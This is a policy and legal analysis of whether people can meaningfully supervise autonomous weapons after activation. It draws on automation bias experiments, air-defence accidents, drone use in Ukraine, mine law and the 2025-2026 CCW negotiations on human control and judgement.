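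Military education may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the experiment cannot establish this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The gap remained after the analysis controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This weakens the case that lessons about AI explain the gap, though other parts of the cadets' training might.

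The cadets also switched more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one. Test results help a supervisor only if the tests resemble the attack, which is doubtful for a weapon that nobody has tested against the enemy's latest decoys.

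The task is closest to answering a referral, because each round gave the respondent a case to decide. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test errors of omission. Nobody had to watch an empty screen for 50 minutes and then notice, without a prompt, that something had changed. A supervisor with a veto mostly has to do this kind of monitoring, so the cadets' results provide little evidence of how well such a supervisor would perform.

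### Whether human control of air defence is still meaningful

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that decades of automation in air defence have turned operators from running a system to passively watching it. Operators often lack the time, understanding of the system and knowledge of the situation needed to question its decisions. Governments can then point to the person at the console as evidence of human control, although that person can seldom do more than agree with the system. Bode and Watts fear that this practice is becoming the accepted standard for other weapons.

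The Patriot cases support much of this. An operator with 15 seconds to decide, false targets on the screen and unclear procedures has a veto in name only. The ICRC found that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, but this does not answer the criticism, because an operator who is able to press a button may still be unable to judge when to press it.

Vincennes fits less well, because the machine's information was more accurate than the crew's own reports. Accidents are also a biased sample, because they reveal crews' failures to stop an attack, whereas a correct veto causes no accident and usually no public inquiry. Without a count of successful interventions, nobody can say whether supervision usually fails or does so only occasionally. The accidents show that human control can exist in name only, and they show some of the conditions under which this happens. They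 do not show that it is inevitable, because armed forces can change several of those conditions, such as missing radios and poor displays.

### What the evidence says about remedies

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend training, better design and better organisational processes. The cadets' results suggest that training can help, with the reservations above. Laboratory experiments have also found that people change how much they rely on automation more after a failure than after a run of successes. Exercises should therefore include planted errors, such as a decoy that the software mistakes for a real target, because supervisors may otherwise see their first error in combat.

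Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but that Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An experienced operator may therefore be good at spotting bad advice but still miss problems the system does not flag.

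**Displays and information.** If the main screen on the USS Vincennes had shown that the aircraft was climbing, the crew could have caught the mistaken reports. But a simpler display is not always better. Cummings and colleagues describe military personnel comparing two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed display gave them too much work, while the graphical one, which used software to narrow the options, left out details they needed to understand the problem.

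Independent information seems to help more than explanations of the machine's reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs encouraged users to check the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Although reading scans is very different from supervising weapons, the result supports giving the supervisor in the radar hunt a separate camera and news of the raid before adding a panel that explains why the signal matched.

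Alerts can also direct attention. In a simulation of drone control, software tracked operators' eye movements, predicted when they were about to miss a hazard and warned them. This halved the damage to the drones compared with no warnings. However, the warnings relied on data about where the hazards were, and the munition's software has no data about a cancelled raid.

The missile experiment gives the most direct support for assigning fewer weapons to each person, because it varied the number of weapons and measured the result. It also suggests setting the limit by measuring how busy supervisors are in realistic trials and keeping them well below 70%. A lighter load does not prevent boredom, so one person watching one munition over empty fields may still fail to notice the bus. Short shifts would be a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tested them on weapon crews.

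**Automation that adapts.** Designers can also let the degree of automation change with the workload, which improved performance and awareness in experiments reported by Cummings and colleagues. One version switches the automation off for part of every hour to keep the operator alert, and another gives the machine more of the work when the operator is busy. The second version may be useful for navigation or communications, but if it were applied to the decision to strike, it would remove human judgement in the confused moments when the Patriot crews most needed it. Triggering the change from brain or body signals is even harder, because the readings are noisy and differ greatly between people.

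### Needless stops as well as missed ones

Tests of supervisors have to count needless stops as well as missed unlawful strikes, because a supervisor who stopped every strike would miss no unlawful ones but make the weapon useless. Suppose that 10 of 200 planned strikes have become unlawful. A supervisor stops 8 of those 10, but also stops 19 of the 190 lawful strikes, or one in ten. More than two-thirds of the supervisor's 27 stops are needless. That many needless stops may be acceptable in the radar hunt, but not for a ship's gun.

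Very little of the evidence measures both errors: allowing an attack that should be stopped, and stopping one that should go ahead. The missile experiment scored how well operators reassigned missiles, not whether they stopped the right ones. Horowitz and Kahn mainly counted changed answers. The West Point researchers tried to measure both following bad advice and rejecting good advice, but their second measure seems to include people who had agreed with the machine all along. The accident inquiries examined attacks that should not have happened, so they would have missed cases where a battery wrongly held its fire.

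The remedies could also lead supervisors to miss fewer faulty attacks but stop more sound ones. Crews who have just trained against planted decoys may mistake real targets for decoys, and a display that highlights every vehicle near a target may prompt them to stop strikes that endanger no bystanders. A useful trial would mix ordinary attacks with a few that have gone wrong, without telling supervisors how many, and report the two kinds of error separately.

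## Attacks that a supervisor cannot reach or is too slow to stop

Even a supervisor who judges correctly cannot prevent a strike if the command to stop arrives too late or not at all. The enemy may jam the radio link, or the attacker may keep it silent on purpose. An engagement may last only seconds, or a swarm may carry out more strikes than anyone can follow. In any of these cases, the attacker needs another safeguard against changes in the situation after activation, or a different weapon.

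### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a 2025 attack by a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa on abandoned warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Another pilot had tried twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. Lipa used a Bumblebee, whose software can complete an attack alone. He and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, chose a building and flicked a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the building.

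Links tend to fail when a supervisor most needs them. Both armies place jammers around command bunkers and artillery positions, so the picture breaks up as the drone gets close. The drone's own movements can also break the link. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink satellites and can lose them when it dives steeply.

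Lipa's drone is one of several designs that can finish an attack alone. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells Underdog, a module that fits other manufacturers' drones. The pilot places a cursor on a building or vehicle and approves the attack, and the software steers from there. The New York Times reports that early versions worked from 400 metres away and that the range had reached 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the final run would have grown from about 14 seconds to 72. While the link works, the pilot can take back control. In a trial, a test pilot repeatedly pulled the drone away just before it would have hit a car. If the link is lost, nobody can call off the strike, even if a bus arrives at the target during those 72 seconds.

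NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, though drones under full human control were still far more common.

### Locking on and selecting a new target

By the time Lipa's drone lost its link, a person had already looked at the building and decided to attack it. The software only had to keep tracking the building. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

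In the short time between lock-on and impact, people may walk up to the target, its crew may surrender, or the software may lose track of what the pilot chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and struck a pile of debris, an error that might have hit a civilian car in a town.

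A drone that selects a new target after losing its link is much harder to justify, because nobody has looked at what it will hit. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to an area and that searches for a target by itself if contact fails. He warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error could make it a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

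The radar hunt gives a rough idea of the difference. If the link fails halfway through the hour, a munition that is allowed only to finish a strike on a radar the supervisor has just cleared is exposed to changes around that radar for, say, 72 seconds. A munition that keeps searching is exposed to changes around all four radars for half an hour, which is 100 times the exposure if deviations occur at a constant rate.

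On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no person controlled the final attack. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. The one that killed the civilians contained a small Nvidia computer with stored images of the terrain and code for recognising certain types of target. An operator apparently programmed such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where it selected an object like a propane tank. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

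This account comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have called the drone off, but weaker evidence of how it selected its target. If a person chose that petrol station and the drone selected only which tank to hit, the case is close to the line the chair of the Geneva talks drew between a class of targets and a specific group.

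Even with a working link to the weapon, a supervisor might not have saved anyone. Planners can foresee before launch that a petrol station will have customers, so the first legal question is whether anyone could lawfully have ordered the attack.

### The military case against mandatory supervision

If a weapon may strike only while a supervisor can reach it, the enemy can stop it from striking by jamming the link. Transmissions also help the enemy find the weapon and its operators, whereas the drones at Zaporizhzhia gave off no radio signal. Delay can also endanger the attacker's own troops, because a rocket launcher that survives another ten minutes may fire at them again.

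These objections are strongest for weapons that search deep in enemy territory. Near the front, jamming alone does not mean that a drone has to operate without supervision, because it can trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam or locate. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia and Ukraine both struggled with machine learning on drones in 2024 and early 2025, and produced more fibre-optic drones instead. A cable would be of little use, however, to a munition circling for an hour over 100 square kilometres.

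Ukraine is under as much pressure from jamming as any country. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* reports Ukraine's position that a human operator must always make the final decision to strike. Locking on to a target is compatible with this position because a person makes the decision before the link fails. However, Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

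### Varying the human role with the mission

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that too much of the debate is about what an operator can do after activation. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He wants US policy to define appropriate human judgement through four requirements: trained and certified operators, clear authority to launch, restrictions suited to the mission, and investigations when something goes wrong.

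He applies them to three kinds of mission:

- **Hunting critical targets.** Planners send weapons into areas where communications are poor, with limits on place and time. The weapons might search for rocket launchers, or for tents that give off a lot of radio signals. Nobody may see many of the strikes.
- **Protection.** Small drones surround a unit and fly into approaching enemy drones. An operator supervises them on a tablet, but the commander can release the operator from this task if the enemy is about to overrun the unit.
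- **Denying terrain.** Loitering munitions watch a supply road and attack convoys. Unlike with ordinary mines, operators can switch them off to let friendly or neutral traffic through.

Deveraux is right that the three missions call for different kinds of supervision. A drone that destroys another drone over open ground endangers few people, so it would make little sense to distract a soldier in a firefight to watch it. His supply road example is less convincing, because one of his suggested settings would allow an attack on any group of three or more vehicles, including three buses full of refugees. In another example he limits the weapons to armoured or tracked vehicles, which would remove most of that danger.

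His claim that a human is always in the loop is close to the Dutch "wider loop", and both obscure whether anyone can stop the weapon.

Even Deveraux's planning checklist includes a limit on how long a weapon may operate without human contact. He reads the current US directive as requiring a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits to get new guidance, or else destroy itself or return to base. He considers this requirement an extra burden where communications are poor.

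### Engagements that last seconds

In an invented example, a ship detects a missile 9 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, which will hit in 30 seconds. A veto that takes 32 seconds, as in the time budget for the radar hunt, would come after the missile had hit.

Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, calls a crew with an automatic defence system a centaur, in which a human head directs a powerful animal body. Deveraux contrasts this with the minotaur proposed by the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, in which the machine is the head and people are the body. Deveraux thinks the minotaur describes missile defence better, because people do most of their work before activation and little afterwards.

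He adds that armed forces accept this arrangement despite several well-known accidents, mainly because a person cannot react quickly enough. He expects them to make the same argument for offensive weapons as combat speeds up. But an attacker, unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, can often choose how quickly to act.

### More strikes than people can follow

A swarm can overwhelm a supervisor even if every communication link works. Firstpost describes Ukrainian software that lets one drone find an enemy position and two armed drones decide which of them will bomb it and when. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, the swarm bases such decisions on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. The drones keep attacking until they detect that they have destroyed the target, and if they fail to do so, they could still be bombing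 when rescuers arrive.

One person could plausibly watch three drones, but some developers want far larger numbers. The Kyiv Independent reports that Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone entrepreneur, sees full autonomy as a way to multiply the country's small-drone forces by 100.

Suppose a swarm makes 50 strikes in half an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checks take 25 minutes, or 83% of the supervisor's time, well above the 70% at which operators' performance declined in the Tomahawk experiment. Strikes also tend to come in bursts. If ten are due in the same minute, checking them all in that minute takes at least five supervisors working without a pause.

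A supervisor could instead control the swarm as a group. If headquarters cancelled the raid, the supervisor could suspend all strikes with one command, without examining 50 targets. A group command is less suitable if one soldier surrenders, because somebody first has to notice him among everything the swarm is watching. The command must also reach every drone. Firstpost reports that an early version of the Ukrainian software overloaded the drones' networks by making them share too much data. Such an overload could also delay an order to stop.

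The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that emerge only from the interaction of their members, so users could estimate their effects only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate those effects and concludes that such swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This conclusion seems too broad, since commanders also estimate the effects of artillery as probabilities. It is better supported for swarms whose behaviour nobody can test in conditions close to those of the attack.

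### What can replace a supervisor

Attackers have four main substitutes when supervision is unavailable or too slow:

| Substitute | What it handles | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| No strike once the link is lost | Any change after the loss, including a surrender or a cancelled raid | Problems the supervisor had already missed, or false pictures on a working link |
| Time limit | Changes that come after the limit | Changes that come before it |
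| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | A weapon that has missed, got lost or outlived its purpose | A wrong strike while the weapon is active |
| Area without civilians | Most changes in expected civilian harm | Surrender, wounds, friendly troops, or a weapon that strays out of the area |

A rule that the weapon may not strike once its link is lost comes closest to replacing the supervisor, because it covers changes that the weapon's sensors could never detect. Its main weakness is that the enemy could protect every radar with a jammer. Designers also have to decide how long the link must be silent before it counts as lost. A munition that waits ten seconds may strike during that time, while one that waits only one second may abandon a sound attack whenever a dive turns its antenna away from a satellite.

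A compromise would let a munition that loses its link finish a strike on a target the supervisor had already cleared, but not select another. This would preserve most of the military benefit of locking on. It would not protect a bus that arrives after the link fails, so designers would still have to keep the permitted run to the target short. If the link returned, the supervisor would have to look at the area again before letting the munition resume its search.

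A time limit on attacks works without a communications link, so jamming cannot defeat it. It protects people better if it starts when a supervisor last saw the target area rather than at activation. A ten-minute limit on lost contact would prevent a strike based on a picture half an hour old, but it would not protect families who stop beside a targeted radar two minutes after the link fails.

**Areas without civilians.** Using the weapon only in deep water or empty desert removes most questions of proportionality, even if the raid is cancelled, but it does not protect a tank crew that is surrendering. A commander who relies on this substitute for supervision also needs a way to keep civilians out, or at least to detect them if they enter.

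In the radar hunt, a rule against striking after link loss would address the raid's cancellation only if the link had already failed. If the link still worked, someone would have to send the order to stop. The other three substitutes would not detect the cancellation.

### What mine law adds

Since nobody decides when a mine explodes, states have been writing rules that require mines to shut off automatically for more than a century. The ICRC traces these rules to the 1907 Hague convention on submarine contact mines, which sought to protect peaceful shipping during war. Article 1 required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, and anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The convention also banned laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant ships, and required precautions for shipping.

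The 1907 rule required a drifting mine to become harmless after control of it was lost, which makes the rule a useful precedent for a weapon that stops attacking when its link fails. However, the rule allowed the mine to stay dangerous for up to an hour, which is as long as the whole radar hunt.

States agreed rules for landmines in 1980, found them inadequate and replaced them in 1996 with Amended Protocol II. The protocol requires measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limits how long some mines may work. For anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, its technical annex allows no more than 10% to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. These mines must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A field of 1,000 such mines could therefore meet these limits with 100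 still live after 30 days and one after 120 days.

The ICRC's proposed safeguards for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop follow the same pattern. In the radar hunt, they would reduce the danger to a farmer who later found an unexploded munition, but they would not make any strike during the hour more accurate. Amended Protocol II likewise limited how long mines remained dangerous but did not enable them to distinguish a soldier from a child. Most states soon went further and banned anti-personnel mines.

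Deveraux draws a different lesson from mines, pointing out that the US military has long trusted weapons that strike without a person choosing the time or target. His example, the anti-submarine mine CAPTOR, is a favourable one, because a deep-water mine that responds only to submarines threatens few civilians. Mines have a much worse record on land, where people farm and walk to school. But the law still permits anti-vehicle mines, so it does not support a general rule that somebody must be able to stop every weapon.

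### When the attacker must choose another weapon

The ICRC interprets the duty to take precautions to mean that a weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to stop an attack if the attacker could feasibly have used a weapon that a person can stop. By the same reasoning, the ICRC holds that an attacker may have to use a different weapon if an autonomous one would make it impossible to warn civilians before an attack and the alternative would not.

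**Defence against incoming missiles.** In the example of the ship, requiring approval for each shot would give the crew no more time, because the enemy's missile sets the 30-second limit. Waiting for the supervisor could kill everyone on board, so the ICRC's argument does not require the crew to give up automatic fire.

An air-defence crew can feasibly announce a danger zone, keep track of civilian flights and switch on automatic fire only when an attack is likely. If a slow aircraft appears 80 kilometres away, the crew has time to identify it, and the speed of missile attacks does not excuse failing to identify it. The Patriot crews in Iraq typically left their system in automatic mode, so their short veto period resulted partly from how they operated it. Over a city, the crew must also consider where the interceptor and the wreckage will fall.

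**An offensive strike in a town.** Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a town. One available munition can search the streets and strike within three seconds of finding a match. Another sends video to a pilot, who chooses the target and can break off the attack. The launcher will probably stay where it is for ten minutes, so striking within three seconds would be the commander's choice. If the second munition is ready, has a good chance of success and does not put its crew in serious danger, the ICRC's argument strongly favours using it.

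The choice is harder if the launcher is about to fire on the commander's own troops, because a minute's delay could get some of them killed. Under the law, what is feasible depends partly on that danger, and Deveraux likewise argues that a commander whose position is about to fall needs less certainty about a target than one planning a strike in advance. But the weapon could still mistake a delivery truck for a rocket launcher, however great the danger to the troops. A pilot could look at the target first and still lock a drone on to it within seconds.

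Jamming might make the pilot's munition unusable. The commander could then try a fibre-optic drone, wait for the launcher to leave the town or attack the jammer first. If none of these is feasible, that does not make the searching munition lawful. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon applies only among attacks that would otherwise be lawful, and the commander must still expect every strike the munition could make to satisfy distinction and proportionality. Commanders will seldom be able to expect that in streets full of similar trucks, so they may have to hold fire. Deveraux also suggests restricting autonomous weapons over dense urban centres.

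## What governments have agreed and what they dispute

Most governments accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether a commander can exercise all of that control before activation, and about whether new law is necessary.

Governments' main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. The treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High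 Contracting Parties*, he said the report included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and measures for exercising that control.

The report contains "elements of an instrument" but is not itself a treaty and binds nobody. The group deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or something weaker.

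### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In the 18 December 2025 version of its working draft, known as the rolling text, the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. That phrase is central to the talks. The group changed the draft considerably before September, but the December version lists the practical measures that governments later argued about.

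"Context-appropriate" means that the kind and amount of control depend on the weapon and the situation. A gun defending a ship on the open sea would need less control than a munition searching a town. The phrase does not specify when people must exercise that control. According to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether the term allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target (*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). If it did, careful planning could sometimes provide enough control.

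It was also unclear whether the phrase described existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing humanitarian law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Australia and Israel still maintained in September 2026 that human control is only a means of complying with existing rules. In their view, a state that complies by other means has done everything the law requires.

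By then the words "context-appropriate" had dropped out of the main sentence, and a separate paragraph dealt with context.

### Three measures in the December draft

Three of the draft's measures bear directly on what happens after activation. In the radar hunt they would work like this:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | In the radar hunt | Whether anyone must act after activation |
|---|---|---|
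| Users can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The commander sets the signal, the hour, the box and the four strikes | No |
| The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | The munition cannot extend its own hour or add a second signal to its list | Only if the parameters are to change |
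| People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it has a mechanism such as self-destruction | The munition has a stop command, a timer or both | No, if it has the timer |

The draft backs the first measure with a prohibition on using any autonomous weapon whose effects in attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The other measures are weaker because the draft says only that states "should" ensure them. The prohibition does not mention a supervisor, but it could sometimes make one necessary. If a street changes so quickly that no forecast stays accurate for ten minutes, the user may be able to limit the weapon's effects only by having somebody watch and intervene.

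The measure on mission parameters restricts the weapon's software, including any that learns during the attack. It does not help when the parameters have become wrong. If headquarters cancels the raid but the munition continues as the commander instructed, it still satisfies the measure.

Governments also disagreed about who could authorise a change. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, Belgium objected to a version that allowed any human to do so. It feared that a weapon might propose a change and an employee of its manufacturer would approve it, and asked for the text to specify a person operating the system. Israel had the opposite concern. It said that software might lawfully update itself within limits set in advance, without needing a person in real time.

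### How a timer could satisfy the draft

The "and/or" in the third measure lets a state choose between a weapon that people can switch off and one that switches itself off. A munition with no radio link could therefore satisfy the measure if it destroyed itself after an hour, even though nobody could call off a strike during that hour. With "and" alone, the draft would have called for both a way to deactivate the weapon and a backup mechanism in case that failed.

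The September debate did not move clearly towards requiring a live supervisor. China pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and proposed that developers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on a weapon's operation. It preferred a rule, modelled on the landmine protocol (Amended Protocol II), requiring users, where feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer served its military purpose. In the radar hunt, the cancelled raid might trigger that rule, but only if news of the cancellation could reach the munition.

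The limit on the number of engagements may do more to preserve human judgement than the deactivation measure. The chair's September proposal removed the limit from the list, which Denmark welcomed, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway accepted that the broader words "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that requiring someone to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep the weapon's results in line with human judgement. If the munition needed new permission after each strike, somebody would have to reconsider the attack up to three times, without having to watch it constantly. The controller at Grdelica had a similar chance to reconsider before releasing the second bomb.

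### Whether control can end at activation

The sharpest disagreement on 1 September was over a sentence the chair had proposed. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with humanitarian law.

Norway read this to mean that a decision before activation was enough. It replied that such a decision is sometimes enough but not always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan saw a similar problem in the word "provided". A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

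Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Norway agreed and suggested adding that this ability must cover cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment. Both versions would have applied after activation without requiring constant monitoring.

Singapore called the Irish wording impossible to put into practice. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person may have no time to intervene meaningfully. It also said that constant control seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software can abort it at any time.

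These are good objections to a requirement that somebody be able to stop the weapon at every instant, but they are weaker against a requirement that applies only when there is time to intervene. The munition in the radar hunt becomes impossible to stop only in the last seconds of its dive, after perhaps half an hour of searching in which a person could have stopped it. Its software can abort the attack only for reasons it can detect, and it cannot detect that the raid has been cancelled.

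Norway told Singapore that the capacity was meant to ensure that when the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain time, that person can apply it to the weapon at that time. Air-defence crews with only seconds to react could meet this standard, because the law does not require a judgement that nobody has time to make. The standard would be harder to meet with a munition that searches for an hour without a communications link. But it depends on when the law requires a new judgement, and governments disagree about that too.

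Pakistan and the United States both accepted that people should put their judgements into effect, including through measures taken beforehand. Pakistan said their positions differed because acting with care, which is a standard of conduct, is not the same as having the capacity to do something. For example, a commander can plan the radar hunt with great care and still have no way to stop it.

### The order of the words

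Much of the debate concerned whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel and the United Kingdom preferred the second version. Israel argued that if the first were read as a single concept, people might infer that ongoing human control was required, whereas states might exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance might need.

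Pakistan answered that if "human" describes only "judgement", readers might think a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered the same day, likewise recommended attaching "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Sri Lanka went further and opposed the term "indirect", which it saw as a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision.

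The word order "control and human judgment" prevailed. In a United Nations transcript of the final hours before adoption, Türkiye refers to that phrase throughout the text. The order was a concession to governments that did not want to imply ongoing control, though the chair's proposal had also stated that human beings exercise the control. The word order alone does not show that states agreed to let control end at activation.

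### How governments read the result

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It also stated for the record that the references should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

Sri Lanka was one of the few governments that had asked for constant direct control. Norway and Pakistan wanted a continuing ability to intervene, but both had accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary. Türkiye's statement therefore rules out very little, and it is compatible with requiring that a supervisor be able to suspend the radar hunt when families arrive.

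Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said in its statement that the word "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has. It added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as settled customary law. On this reading, the report would not give Türkiye a new duty to cancel attacks or strengthen the argument that customary law imposes one.

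Russia told the September preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance but that states should decide its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Under this approach, a state could adopt the Dutch "wider loop" and count a careful decision to activate a weapon as sufficient control.

The United States was more specific, and closer to supporting intervention than its opposition to a binding treaty might suggest. It considered three things always necessary for attacks with autonomous weapons:

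- a responsible chain of command that applies the rules
- an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian harm
- measures to limit that harm

It also offered a clause on feasible measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or to monitor the weapon and intervene in other ways. It presented the clause as an answer to Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. The clause covers much of what a supervisor in the radar hunt would do. But the United States considered such intervention sometimes infeasible, so it did not include the clause among the measures that are always necessary. Under this wording, states would instead dispute whether an attacker who chose a munition without a communications link could claim that stopping it was infeasible.

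The ICRC said during the debate that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Its call for a treaty requiring effective supervision and timely intervention would add to existing law. The ICRC also insisted that the listed measures were a minimum and that states could not choose among them. Canada, Israel and Australia did not want all of them to be mandatory in every case.

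The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged governments to keep the July draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also proposed banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. These omissions matter for supervision because a person cannot easily judge when to intervene if the weapon behaves unpredictably, and cannot add a stop command during an attack if the designers left it out.

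Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for diluting provisions that had broad support. Austria similarly complained at the preparatory meeting, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiations and reads it as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

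### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers what a weapon must do when an engagement goes outside its limits. The revision kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person in or on the loop.

Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Of these limits, the 2012 rule covered only time. Deveraux's 2026 monograph still treats a rule of this kind as current policy.

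The directive therefore regulates the period after activation, but the weapon can comply without a supervisor. A munition that reaches the edge of the box may either stop attacking or refer the decision to an operator. Under either option, it would keep attacking after a radar crew surrendered or headquarters cancelled the raid, because it cannot detect such changes. Its commander would presumably not have intended that.

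The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks. These exempt uses are much like those for which armed forces already have supervised weapons, such as missile defence. The department can still approve an offensive munition that nobody can stop once it is activated.

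The directive is a department policy, so it does not bind other countries, and the department can revise it without their agreement. A treaty rule would be harder to change, which helps explain why governments have argued so much over the legal status of the Geneva text.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Before the conference, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were full members of the convention. That was a majority of its parties, but the consensus rule meant a majority could not open negotiations on its own.

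After five days of talks in November, the conference agreed on a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts. Anews reports that the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026.

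Most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. The choice of verb reflected this disagreement. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said it settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", in remarks Yeni Şafak quotes from Swiss public radio and television. Thoni expected the new talks to clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states can regulate instead.

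The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee can adopt a resolution by vote, so one opponent cannot block it, but the resolution does not oblige any state to join a treaty or change its weapons.

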